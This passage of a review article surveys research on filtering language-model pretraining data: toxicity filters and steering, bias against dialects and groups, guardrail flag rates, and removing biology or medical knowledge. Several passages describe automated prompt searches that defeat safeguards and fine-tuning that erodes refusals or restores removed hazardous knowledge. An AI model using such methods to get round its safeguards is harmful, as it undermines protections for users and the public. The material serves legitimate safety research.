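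Their explanation for what happens next depends on how models represent concepts. Each layer of a model turns the text into a list of numbers, called activations, and a concept such as toxicity roughly corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model learns more concepts than this space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles and some have to overlap. Li and colleagues call the overlap entanglement and define it for concept *i* as

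*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

where *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to every other and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

To see how entanglement depends on the data, researchers trained a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, with four of the patterns rarer than the rest. The rare patterns were more entangled, but as the researchers added more examples of them, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the other patterns' level of about 0.8.

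Steering shifts a model's activations away from the toxicity direction while the model writes, but when that direction is entangled with others, the shift affects them too. If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the one for human anatomy, a shift of 10 units against toxicity also moves the activations 8 units along the anatomy direction, and the model gets worse at anatomy. With an overlap of 0.1, the side effect would be only 1 unit. Li and colleagues therefore expected steering to do more harm to other abilities in a model trained on very little toxic text.

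The experiments on Olmo-1B used probes instead of measuring entanglement. A probe is a simple classifier, which here predicted whether a text was toxic from the activations of one attention head, a small component of the model. Probes were more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan data than on the one trained without any, by an average of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (the 95% confidence interval). This gain is small, but steering changed only the 30 of the model's 384 heads where probes were most accurate, and the 4chan model had more heads on which probes did very well.

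The researchers also counted the toxic words among the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction in each model, and found about 11 for the 4chan model and 6 for the other. Both lists include names for groups of people, so the direction may partly reflect whom a text is about.

The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, with one column for prompts from Toxigen and one for prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web snippets. Loss on ordinary web text shows how much the steering damaged the model.

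| Model | Steering | Toxicity, Toxigen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

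Without steering, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it is less toxic on Toxigen than the C4 model with strong steering, and it loses much less of its general ability. Its advantage on RealToxicityPrompts is smaller. The 4chan model scores 14.3 at a loss of about 2.85, and the C4 model scores 13.3 at a loss of 2.88, so the two are nearly tied.

On Toxigen, toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan posts in the corpus rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares, though it stayed below that of the C4 model. Direct preference optimisation, a common kind of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers, produced a similar U-shaped curve. Toxicity on Toxigen was 38.9 with no 4chan posts, 33.9 at 5%, 27.5 at 10%, 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. Supervised fine-tuning gave a much flatter curve, with toxicity falling by less than two points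 at best.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with a program that searches for prompts that defeat safeguards. Out of 200 harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 38.5% with the 4chan model and 46% with the C4 model under strong steering. But strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss to 3.23, so some of that model's resistance may come from general damage to its abilities.

None of this tests a real toxicity filter. Li and colleagues added posts from one very hostile forum, whereas a filter on C4 also removes novels and medical leaflets. If Mendu and colleagues are right, about one C4 page in fifty is toxic, so the experiment compared "clean" text that was already slightly toxic with text that was much more so. A perfect filter, if one existed, might have a different effect.

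### The case for filtering

Steering and post-training protect only the people who use them, and anyone can download an open base model and run it without either. Without steering or post-training, adding 10% 4chan data raised toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by nearly half. Developers who release base models therefore have a good reason to filter that doesn't apply to companies offering only a finished chatbot.

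The effects of post-training can also wear off. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a safer pretraining corpus would make a model's refusals last longer. The researchers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. All the models then received the same kind of safety training and rarely complied with harmful requests afterwards. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals even though the problems have nothing to do with safety, and tested them again.

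The model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the model pretrained only on safe pages, those with a score of 0, complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues then added other material to the safe pages in stages. Adding rewritten versions of moderately unsafe pages, which explain why the subject is sensitive, lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding invented dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays on the ethics behind the refusals lowered it to 20.0%. The rate fell to 8.4% when the researchers also marked unsafe passages with a special tag during pretraining and steered the finished model away from text likely to carry the tag.

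Removal alone did not help, and the benefit came from what the researchers put in place of the removed text. The removal was very strict, since mild swearing or a passing mention of alcohol was enough to give a page a score of 1. Before any safety training, the ordinary base model completed 44% of harmful prompts, while the model trained with both removal and replacement completed 11%. This supports changing the training data for models that people will use without safety training.

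General ability barely changed. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% with unfiltered text, 42.7% with safe pages alone and 43.5% with the rewritten pages. But the score on TriviaQA, the test that depends most on remembered facts, fell from 35.2% to 33.0% with the rewritten pages. The drop could be chance, though rewriting can also lose detail. For example, Maini and colleagues print an archive caption about a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, and the rewritten version opens as a conversation between a parent and child that gives neither the place nor the year.

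In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) retested variants of one of the filtered models and found that these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no particular facts.

Better classifiers might reduce the harm that filters do. On the 491 labelled pages, Mendu and colleagues' GPT-4o prompt had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79, performing much better than Perspective. To filter web-scale corpora, they trained a small model called HarmFormer to imitate the GPT-4o classifier. HarmFormer scored 0.88 and 0.81, measured against GPT-4o's labels rather than human ones. For hate and violence, its scores were only 0.59 and 0.44. Many of its false alarms were news reports that quoted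 hateful statements.

Language models used as classifiers also make stranger mistakes. Maini and colleagues tried one that gave an article about motorised sunglasses a score of 4 out of 5, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Mendu and colleagues did not train a model on their filtered text, so they could not tell whether a more accurate filter avoids the losses that Longpre and colleagues measured.

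### Toxic output and social bias

A model can treat groups of people unequally without using toxic language. For example, a toxicity classifier won't flag reference letters that praise men for brilliance and women for kindness. One of the tests used by Longpre and colleagues is called "representational bias", but it counts toxic replies to prompts about gender, race and religion. Such replies fell from 3.9% to 1.2% under the strictest filter on C4. The model was less abusive about these groups, but it may have reproduced the same stereotypes.

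In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained very small models on about 100 million words, including children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia, and measured stereotypes directly. Each test item has two versions of a sentence, one of which fits a stereotype. The bias score is the percentage of items for which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, so an unbiased model would score 50.

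About 3.4% of the sentences in the corpus were toxic or hateful. Removing them lowered the bias score significantly and made the model slightly worse at language. Trhlik and colleagues also ran a control that the C4 experiments lacked, in which they removed an equal number of harmless sentences instead. This hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the toxic sentences themselves contributed to the stereotypes.

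When the researchers had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting model may have introduced its own biases. Many stereotypes may also have remained after the insults were removed.

Much bias comes from text that no toxicity filter would flag. In the corpus Trhlik and colleagues used, for example, words for men made up 2.07% of the text and words for women 1.03%. They clearly reduced bias without removing anything, by adding a copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, with the gender swapped. A filter can also add bias if it flags some groups' writing more often than others'.

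The models in this study fill in missing words and cannot hold a conversation. Earlier research has found only a limited correlation between sentence-preference tests and unfair treatment in practical tasks. Trhlik and colleagues say that promising methods still need checking on larger models. Filtering hateful text probably reduces some stereotypes, but there is little evidence here that it would make a chatbot's advice fairer.

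### Larger and newer models

The controlled comparisons of toxicity filtering described here use models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses models with up to 7 billion, but it fine-tunes existing models on detoxified text instead of pretraining new ones. Mendu and colleagues tested six base models from Google, Meta and Mistral, the largest with 27 billion parameters. On average, about 12% of non-toxic openings led to a toxic continuation, and the rates were similar across models. These models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of filtering.

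The argument about entanglement could weaken with scale. For *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the largest overlap cannot be smaller than

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) *M*))

This gives a minimum overlap of 0.43 for the tiny model with 12 patterns in four dimensions. When there are far more concepts than dimensions, the minimum is roughly 1/√*M*, or about 0.03 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.01 for 8,192. A large model therefore has room to keep toxicity nearly separate from everything else, even if the concept is rare. But training may not achieve that separation, since the overlaps in the tiny model were around 0.8, nearly twice the minimum.

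Large models also train on so much text that an imperfect filter leaves a lot of toxic text behind. If 2% of a 15-trillion-token corpus were toxic, that would be 300 billion tokens, more than ten times the total that Li and colleagues used to train any of their models. If a model needs a certain *amount* of toxic text to represent toxicity well, a large developer can filter heavily without losing the benefit. If it needs a certain *share*, the same filter could make the model harder to detoxify. Li and colleagues varied both together, so we can't tell from their experiment which one matters. They advise developers to find the right proportion by testing.

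## Whose writing do these filters remove?

Filters meant to remove toxic text also remove harmless pages, and some groups lose far more of them than others. The evidence is strongest for word lists, which have removed a large share of the pages classed as African American English and many ordinary pages about gay people. Researchers know much less about whether models trained on the filtered text serve these groups worse.

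### What C4's word list took out

The word list used to filter C4 began as a way to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped only the word-list filter. The filter cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, removing about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

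Most of the excluded pages were apparently not about sex. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, while others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 such removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual. Although the list correctly excluded most of these pages, it also excluded ordinary writing about gay life, including several pages about same-sex marriage or dating.

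The differences between varieties of English were larger. The list removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English. Of the documents left in C4, 97.8% were White-aligned and 0.07% were African American English. One likely reason is that the list includes a reclaimed slur and treats it the same whoever uses it, although people find it less offensive when a Black speaker does.

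### How a program guesses a dialect

Dodge and colleagues could not know who wrote each page, so they used a classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built for tweets in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. Blodgett and colleagues collected 59 million American tweets with location data and matched each one to census figures for its neighbourhood, typically an area of 600 to 3,000 people. For each user, they averaged the shares of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the neighbourhoods the user tweeted from.

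They then fitted a model in which each word of a tweet belongs to one of four varieties of English, one for each group. The fitting procedure goes through the words again and again and reassigns each to variety *k* with a probability proportional to

[*n*(*w*, *k*) + β/*V*] / [*n*(*k*) + β] × [*m*(*k*) + α π(*k*)] / [*m* + α]

The first part is roughly the share of all words in variety *k* that are the word *w*. The second part is roughly the share of the tweet's other words that belong to *k*, pulled towards π(*k*), the group's share of the residents. The constant α sets the strength of that pull, while β and the vocabulary size *V* keep rare words from getting a probability of zero.

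This works well for tweets. "Talmbout", a spelling of "talking about", was about 810 times as likely in the Black-aligned variety as in the others. Blodgett and colleagues also tested 31 spellings that earlier research had linked to African American pronunciation, and 30 were more likely in this variety. But they were unsure what the model had learned in the Hispanic category and left it out of their analysis, so the 32% in C4 is hard to interpret.

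Web pages are also very different from tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read texts from C4 that the classifier had picked out. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

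The 42% figure therefore partly reflects pages that are not in the dialect. Using the same classifier, Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 African American English documents before applying the word list and 280,604 after, a loss of 37%. They also ran a second program that detects grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and every construction it tracks was rarer after filtering. This check is not fully independent, because the first classifier had selected the pages. The word list still seems to reduce the amount of African American English, though the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

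### Newer filters

Few developers now use a word list alone. Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters, including classifiers for language, toxicity and quality, on equal numbers of web pages classed as African American English and White-aligned English. Thirteen gave the African American English pages lower scores on average, which made those pages more likely to be removed. Strict quality filtering seems to have an especially large effect. Documents classed as African American English make up about 0.03% of FineWeb but only 0.0009% of its educational selection, FineWeb-Edu. Some of the missing documents may be lists of rappers' names, which have little educational value.

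Outsiders can test only the filters that developers publish. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers increasingly withhold their filtering code and its results. For ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a strategy for filtering harmful text. They call the open corpus Dolma a notable exception because its developers tested their toxicity classifier on several varieties of English.

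Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. In each sample, they found about 128,000 mentions of people listed in the database Wikidata and calculated what percentage of those mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

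| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase (list of slurs) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
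| Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The toxicity filters generally removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, with no consistent pattern by origin. Part of the gap comes from subject matter. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common for Western women in the unfiltered text. The two quality filters removed far more text and removed mentions of men more often, yet they kept most of the sentences the toxicity filters had flagged. The experiment covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it shows little about how filters treat writing by or about ordinary women.

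### Transgender and Central American mentions

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) tested four filters and three guardrails (models that check the questions a chatbot receives and the answers it gives). The table shows the percentage of sentences each system flagged, grouped by whom the sentence mentions. "Cisgender" means not transgender.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Central Americans |
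|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| HateBase (filter) | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Dolma's classifier (filter) | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT (filter) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

These rates are so high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are a poor guide to how much text each group loses. Suppose the filters together flag 100 out of 1,000 sentences about cisgender people and 50 out of 1,000 about transgender people. At the rates in the table, the word list would remove about 48 of the first thousand and 38 of the second, so transgender people would lose less text despite the higher percentage. In the real data, transgender people may well lose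 more, but we can't tell from the table. The table does show that, of the four filters, only the word list has a clearly higher rate for transgender people.

The Central American figures are strange enough to need another explanation, because in the other regions the word list flagged between 35% and 82% of these sentences. Stranisci and colleagues don't give the number of Central American sentences, but there must be at least 400, since a single HateBase hit among fewer would be more than 0.25% and the reported rate is 0.2%. Repetition is therefore a more plausible explanation than a small sample. A few hundred copies of one sexual advert, or many pages from one website, would produce this pattern, and the paper doesn't report how many different documents the sentences come from. Until someone checks, the 99.3% is weak evidence about how filters treat writing on Central America in general.

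To compare the systems with human judgement, two linguistics students interning with the research team read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The researchers had deliberately chosen more sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so clear abuse that every system catches was underrepresented. The 88.5% is therefore not the filters' overall error rate. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, but they chose "keep" so often that they would have agreed on about 72% by chance.

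The result also depends on what the students had to decide. They weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, rather than judging whether it was toxic. For example, they favoured keeping an advert for call girls in Hyderabad, which many developers would remove. One student reasoned that sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

### From missing text to worse models

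Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on C4 to perform poorly on text by and about minorities, but they did not train a model to check. The filtering might do less harm than they expect, because models can learn a lot from small amounts of text, as GPT-2 did with French.

In the most direct test, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing every page with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These thresholds are far stricter than those of Longpre and colleagues and left 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages, respectively. They then measured the models' loss on Wikipedia sentences about different groups and on tweets in two dialects.

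The model trained on ordinary C4 predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but more for sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, it worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the ordinary model had predicted better than text about European Americans. Filtering also widened the gap between tweets in African American English, on which the ordinary model had a loss of 5.53, and White-aligned tweets, on which it had a loss of 4.77. Even before filtering, that gap meant the model typically gave the correct token less than half as much probability in the African American English tweets.

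All of these models were trained on text from a corpus that the word list had already filtered, so the experiment measures the effect of Perspective, not of the list. It also had no model trained on a random 22% of C4, so some of the uneven damage may come from having less text.

A filter can also do harm that barely shows in the loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens by at most −ln(ε)/*n*. A filter that blocked 99% of a model's drafts about actresses, which users would notice at once, would therefore add at most 0.046 to the loss per token on a 100-token text about one of them.

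Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) report larger effects in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, but they detoxified a finished GPT-2 model by fine-tuning it or steering its output. With one steering method, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. They also gave the models the first halves of tweets in White-aligned English and African American English, and had people judge the continuations. The detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the tweet was in African American English. These results are evidence of how later training or steering can damage or suppress a model's abilities, not of what happens when text is missing from pretraining.

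The newer studies by Deas and Stranisci measure what filters remove, without training models on what is left. The 2021 results may not carry over to today's models, which train on far more text. If 0.07% of a 15-trillion-token corpus were in African American English, it would still contain about 10 billion tokens of the dialect, perhaps enough for a large model to understand it well. Users may also care more about whether a model understands their dialect than whether it imitates it. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English.

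### Would better classifiers solve the problem?

Defenders of filtering can point out that much of the removed text is abusive or pornographic, and that removing it benefits people in the affected groups. In the DeepMind experiment, human raters scored the models' continuations of African American English tweets for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary model's continuations scored 0.11, and those of the most strictly filtered model scored 0.02. The samples were small, but toxicity fell at least as much as it did for White-aligned tweets.

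Classifiers that consider context should also make fewer mistakes than a word list. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment, each of the three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the mentions of women, while the word list removed 3% to 4%. But one classifier, profanity-check, had a larger relative gap between Western women and Western men than the word list did. It removed mentions of the women about four times as often as mentions of the men, while the word list removed them less than twice as often.

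Classifiers can also react to single words. Perspective still rated some text from Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model as toxic, and 30% of that text contained the word "gay". Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. A language model that can distinguish discussion of abuse from abuse, like the one Mendu and colleagues used, might avoid such errors, but its developers would still need to test it on different dialects.

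### Political text

People disagree even more about what counts as politically biased than about what counts as toxic. One sentence in the 2026 study accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as voters. All three guardrails flagged it. None of the four filters did, but they weren't built to. The students would have kept 54 sentences for expressing a political viewpoint and removed 17 for being politically slanted, and another pair of readers might draw that distinction quite differently.

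In practice, the company or research group that writes a guardrail's list of harms makes this decision. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, "politically sensitive" topics accounted for 23% of the flags from Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from the Chinese company Alibaba. Llama Guard, whose categories come from Meta's usage policy, mostly flagged intellectual property and privacy. If a chatbot's guardrail blocks questions about asylum policy, the underlying model may still have been trained on text from all sides of the argument.

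## Can one subject be removed without harming the rest?

Developers sometimes filter training data to keep a model from learning a subject. A company may want a chatbot that can tutor a biology student but knows little about biological weapons. In experiments with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, filtering kept a model from learning most of an unwanted subject and barely changed its scores on general tests. There is less evidence about the effect on closely related subjects, where filtering is most likely to do harm.

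### Precision and recall for a rare target

Lowering a filter's threshold raises its recall, so it misses fewer unwanted pages, but usually lowers its precision, so it removes more harmless ones. This trade-off becomes harsh when the target is rare. Suppose that 2,000 pages in a corpus of a million explain something dangerous, and that a classifier gives every page a score from 0 to 1. With invented but plausible numbers, the developer's options might look like this:

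| Remove pages scoring above | Dangerous pages removed | Harmless pages removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 250 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 85% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1,980 | 37,620 | 99% | 5% |

The lowest threshold leaves only 20 dangerous pages, but it removes 19 harmless pages for each dangerous one. Those harmless pages are less than 4% of the corpus, so removing them would hardly change the score on a general test. But a classifier makes most of its mistakes on pages that resemble the target, such as virology lectures, reports of vaccine trials and histories of epidemics, so a small related subject could lose most of its pages.

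Researchers often combine the two measures into one, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first two rows of the table have almost the same F1, 0.62 and 0.63, but 1,000 dangerous pages remain in the corpus in one case and 300 in the other. A developer worried about weapons would prefer the case with 300.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on biology and laboratory methods that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. The exam is a proxy, and the researchers did not test whether the models could help anyone make a weapon.

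To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, and flagged any document with at least two of the terms. The strong version of the filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of a smaller, more carefully chosen corpus for the last stage of training. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage and cleared nearly half of them. If the classifier was right, only slightly more than half of the documents flagged there were hazardous. The share was probably far lower in the main corpus, since hazardous biology can hardly make up 8% of the web.

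Some of the exam questions could be answered without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing and about 50% for the unfiltered model, which the researchers stopped training at that level. They therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version without options, which checks whether the model assigns the right answer the highest probability. The filtered models scored at about the level of chance on this version. The filter also lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, though slightly less than the best safeguards added after pretraining.

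The filtered models showed no measurable loss in common sense, reading comprehension or 53 exam subjects outside biology, and the effect on school and college biology was minor. But the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because these subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. The results therefore give little evidence about how filtering affected knowledge of the harmless parts of these two subjects, which were the most exposed to the filter.

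Anyone can retrain an open model, so the researchers also tested whether fine-tuning could teach the models the removed material. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and some failed here even after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. The filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning, as one would expect if they had never learned the material.

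That is still only about 1/1,800 of the tokens in the original training run, and an attacker who can run 10,000 steps can run more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good text to be the main obstacle, since WMDP's exams and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

They also mixed deliberately false versions of the biology documents into the last stage of training, but this worked no better than filtering alone. Fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their exam scores, perhaps because the models picked up enough of the subject's style to guess better.

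### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering removes facts from a model's training data, but the model can still use those facts if they appear in its prompt. To test this, the same researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. A chatbot that can search the web may therefore recover much of what its developer filtered out.

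*Deep Ignorance* answers that anyone who could give the model a search tool could also find the page and read it, so the model would add little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the model has to find and combine many sources. However, the experiment doesn't show that filtered models could do such a project. The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand, so the questions mostly tested reading.

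One of the post-training safeguards stopped models from using the abstracts by disrupting how they process text on the subject, and it worked well in combination with filtering. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model on hazardous text and then gave it the abstract, no combination of defences worked.

A company that runs a model on its own servers could make use of the gap by giving only approved scientists access to a database of the removed material, without training a second model.

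### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from a model while keeping its knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because small models have too little dangerous knowledge to measure. Many pages contain both subjects. For example, a page might explain how blood clots, which is biology, and also give the correct dose of warfarin, which is medicine. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents must either discard the explanation or keep the dose.

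They therefore also filtered individual tokens. A classifier with 224 million parameters used the words on both sides of each token to judge whether it was medical, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. In the milder form of filtering, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training doesn't adjust its parameters to predict them. In the stronger form, called removal, a blank marker replaces each medical token, so the model can't read it either. The model could still learn from the first half of a sentence such as "Clotting depends on vitamin K, and warfarin patients should keep their intake steady".

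Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters on educational web pages, using filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods raised the loss on medical papers by the same amount, token filtering raised the loss on biology papers less.

After filtering, the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

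The filtered models still answered health questions, but their correctness on common medical questions was at most a tenth of the unfiltered model's, as judged by a language model. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Another called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer and heart disease. Fluent but wrong answers like these could be more dangerous to a pharmacist's customers than a refusal.

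### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express the strength of a filter as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = *C* / *C*₀(*L*)

Here *C* is the computation used to train the filtered model, *L* is that model's loss on medical text, and *C*₀(*L*) is the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. A filter with no effect has a slowdown of 1. For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. A model trained for 7,000 hours on the token-filtered text therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained for one hour on the same machines.

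The document-filtered model was as good at medicine as an unfiltered one with about 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model was as good as one with about 20 million. These estimates come from the usual rule for using computation efficiently, which the models followed. Under it, training data grow in proportion to the parameters, so computation grows with the square of the parameters. The smallest model in the main experiments had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the measured points and is safer to read as "thousands".

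Token filtering has a built-in advantage on this measure, because it stops the model from training on exactly what the loss measures. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this and used the exams and written answers as a fairer check. Token removal also worked better than document filtering on those, though by less than the two slowdowns suggest.

The slowdown grew with model size under both methods, but this trend may not continue, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. Rathi and Radford call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. When they randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. Lowering the classifier's threshold can compensate if the model is large enough, but it reduces performance somewhat on everything else.

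The 7,000-fold figure also doesn't measure how much work it would take to restore the knowledge. Among the largest models, the token-filtered one needed about 13 times as many tokens of medical text to match the unfiltered model in medicine as a model that had been put through unlearning for medicine. The document-filtered one needed about 1.5 times as many as the unlearned model. Rathi and Radford estimate that a developer could restore a removed subject fairly efficiently without starting from scratch.

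### Teaching a model to refuse what it doesn't know

Models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford tested whether removing medical knowledge likewise makes models worse at recognising medical questions. They trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer all others, then tried them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

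They suggest that the token-filtered model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than recognising abuse, since abuse often consists of ordinary words made offensive by their context. But unfamiliarity is a crude signal, and they got poor results when they used the filtered models' activations to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. A developer could probably train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about infections while still answering questions about migraines.

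### Weaker effects at two companies

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained a "medium" model on the rest. Its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

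(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were noisy. When the researchers made the filter more aggressive, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. The unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so the experiment shows little about how much filtering would reduce the knowledge of a model that would otherwise know these subjects well.

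The experiment also gives a reason to distrust a classifier's test scores. The best of six types of classifier had an F1 of 0.96 on test documents written by language models. Yet when the Anthropic team used it to recheck pages that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

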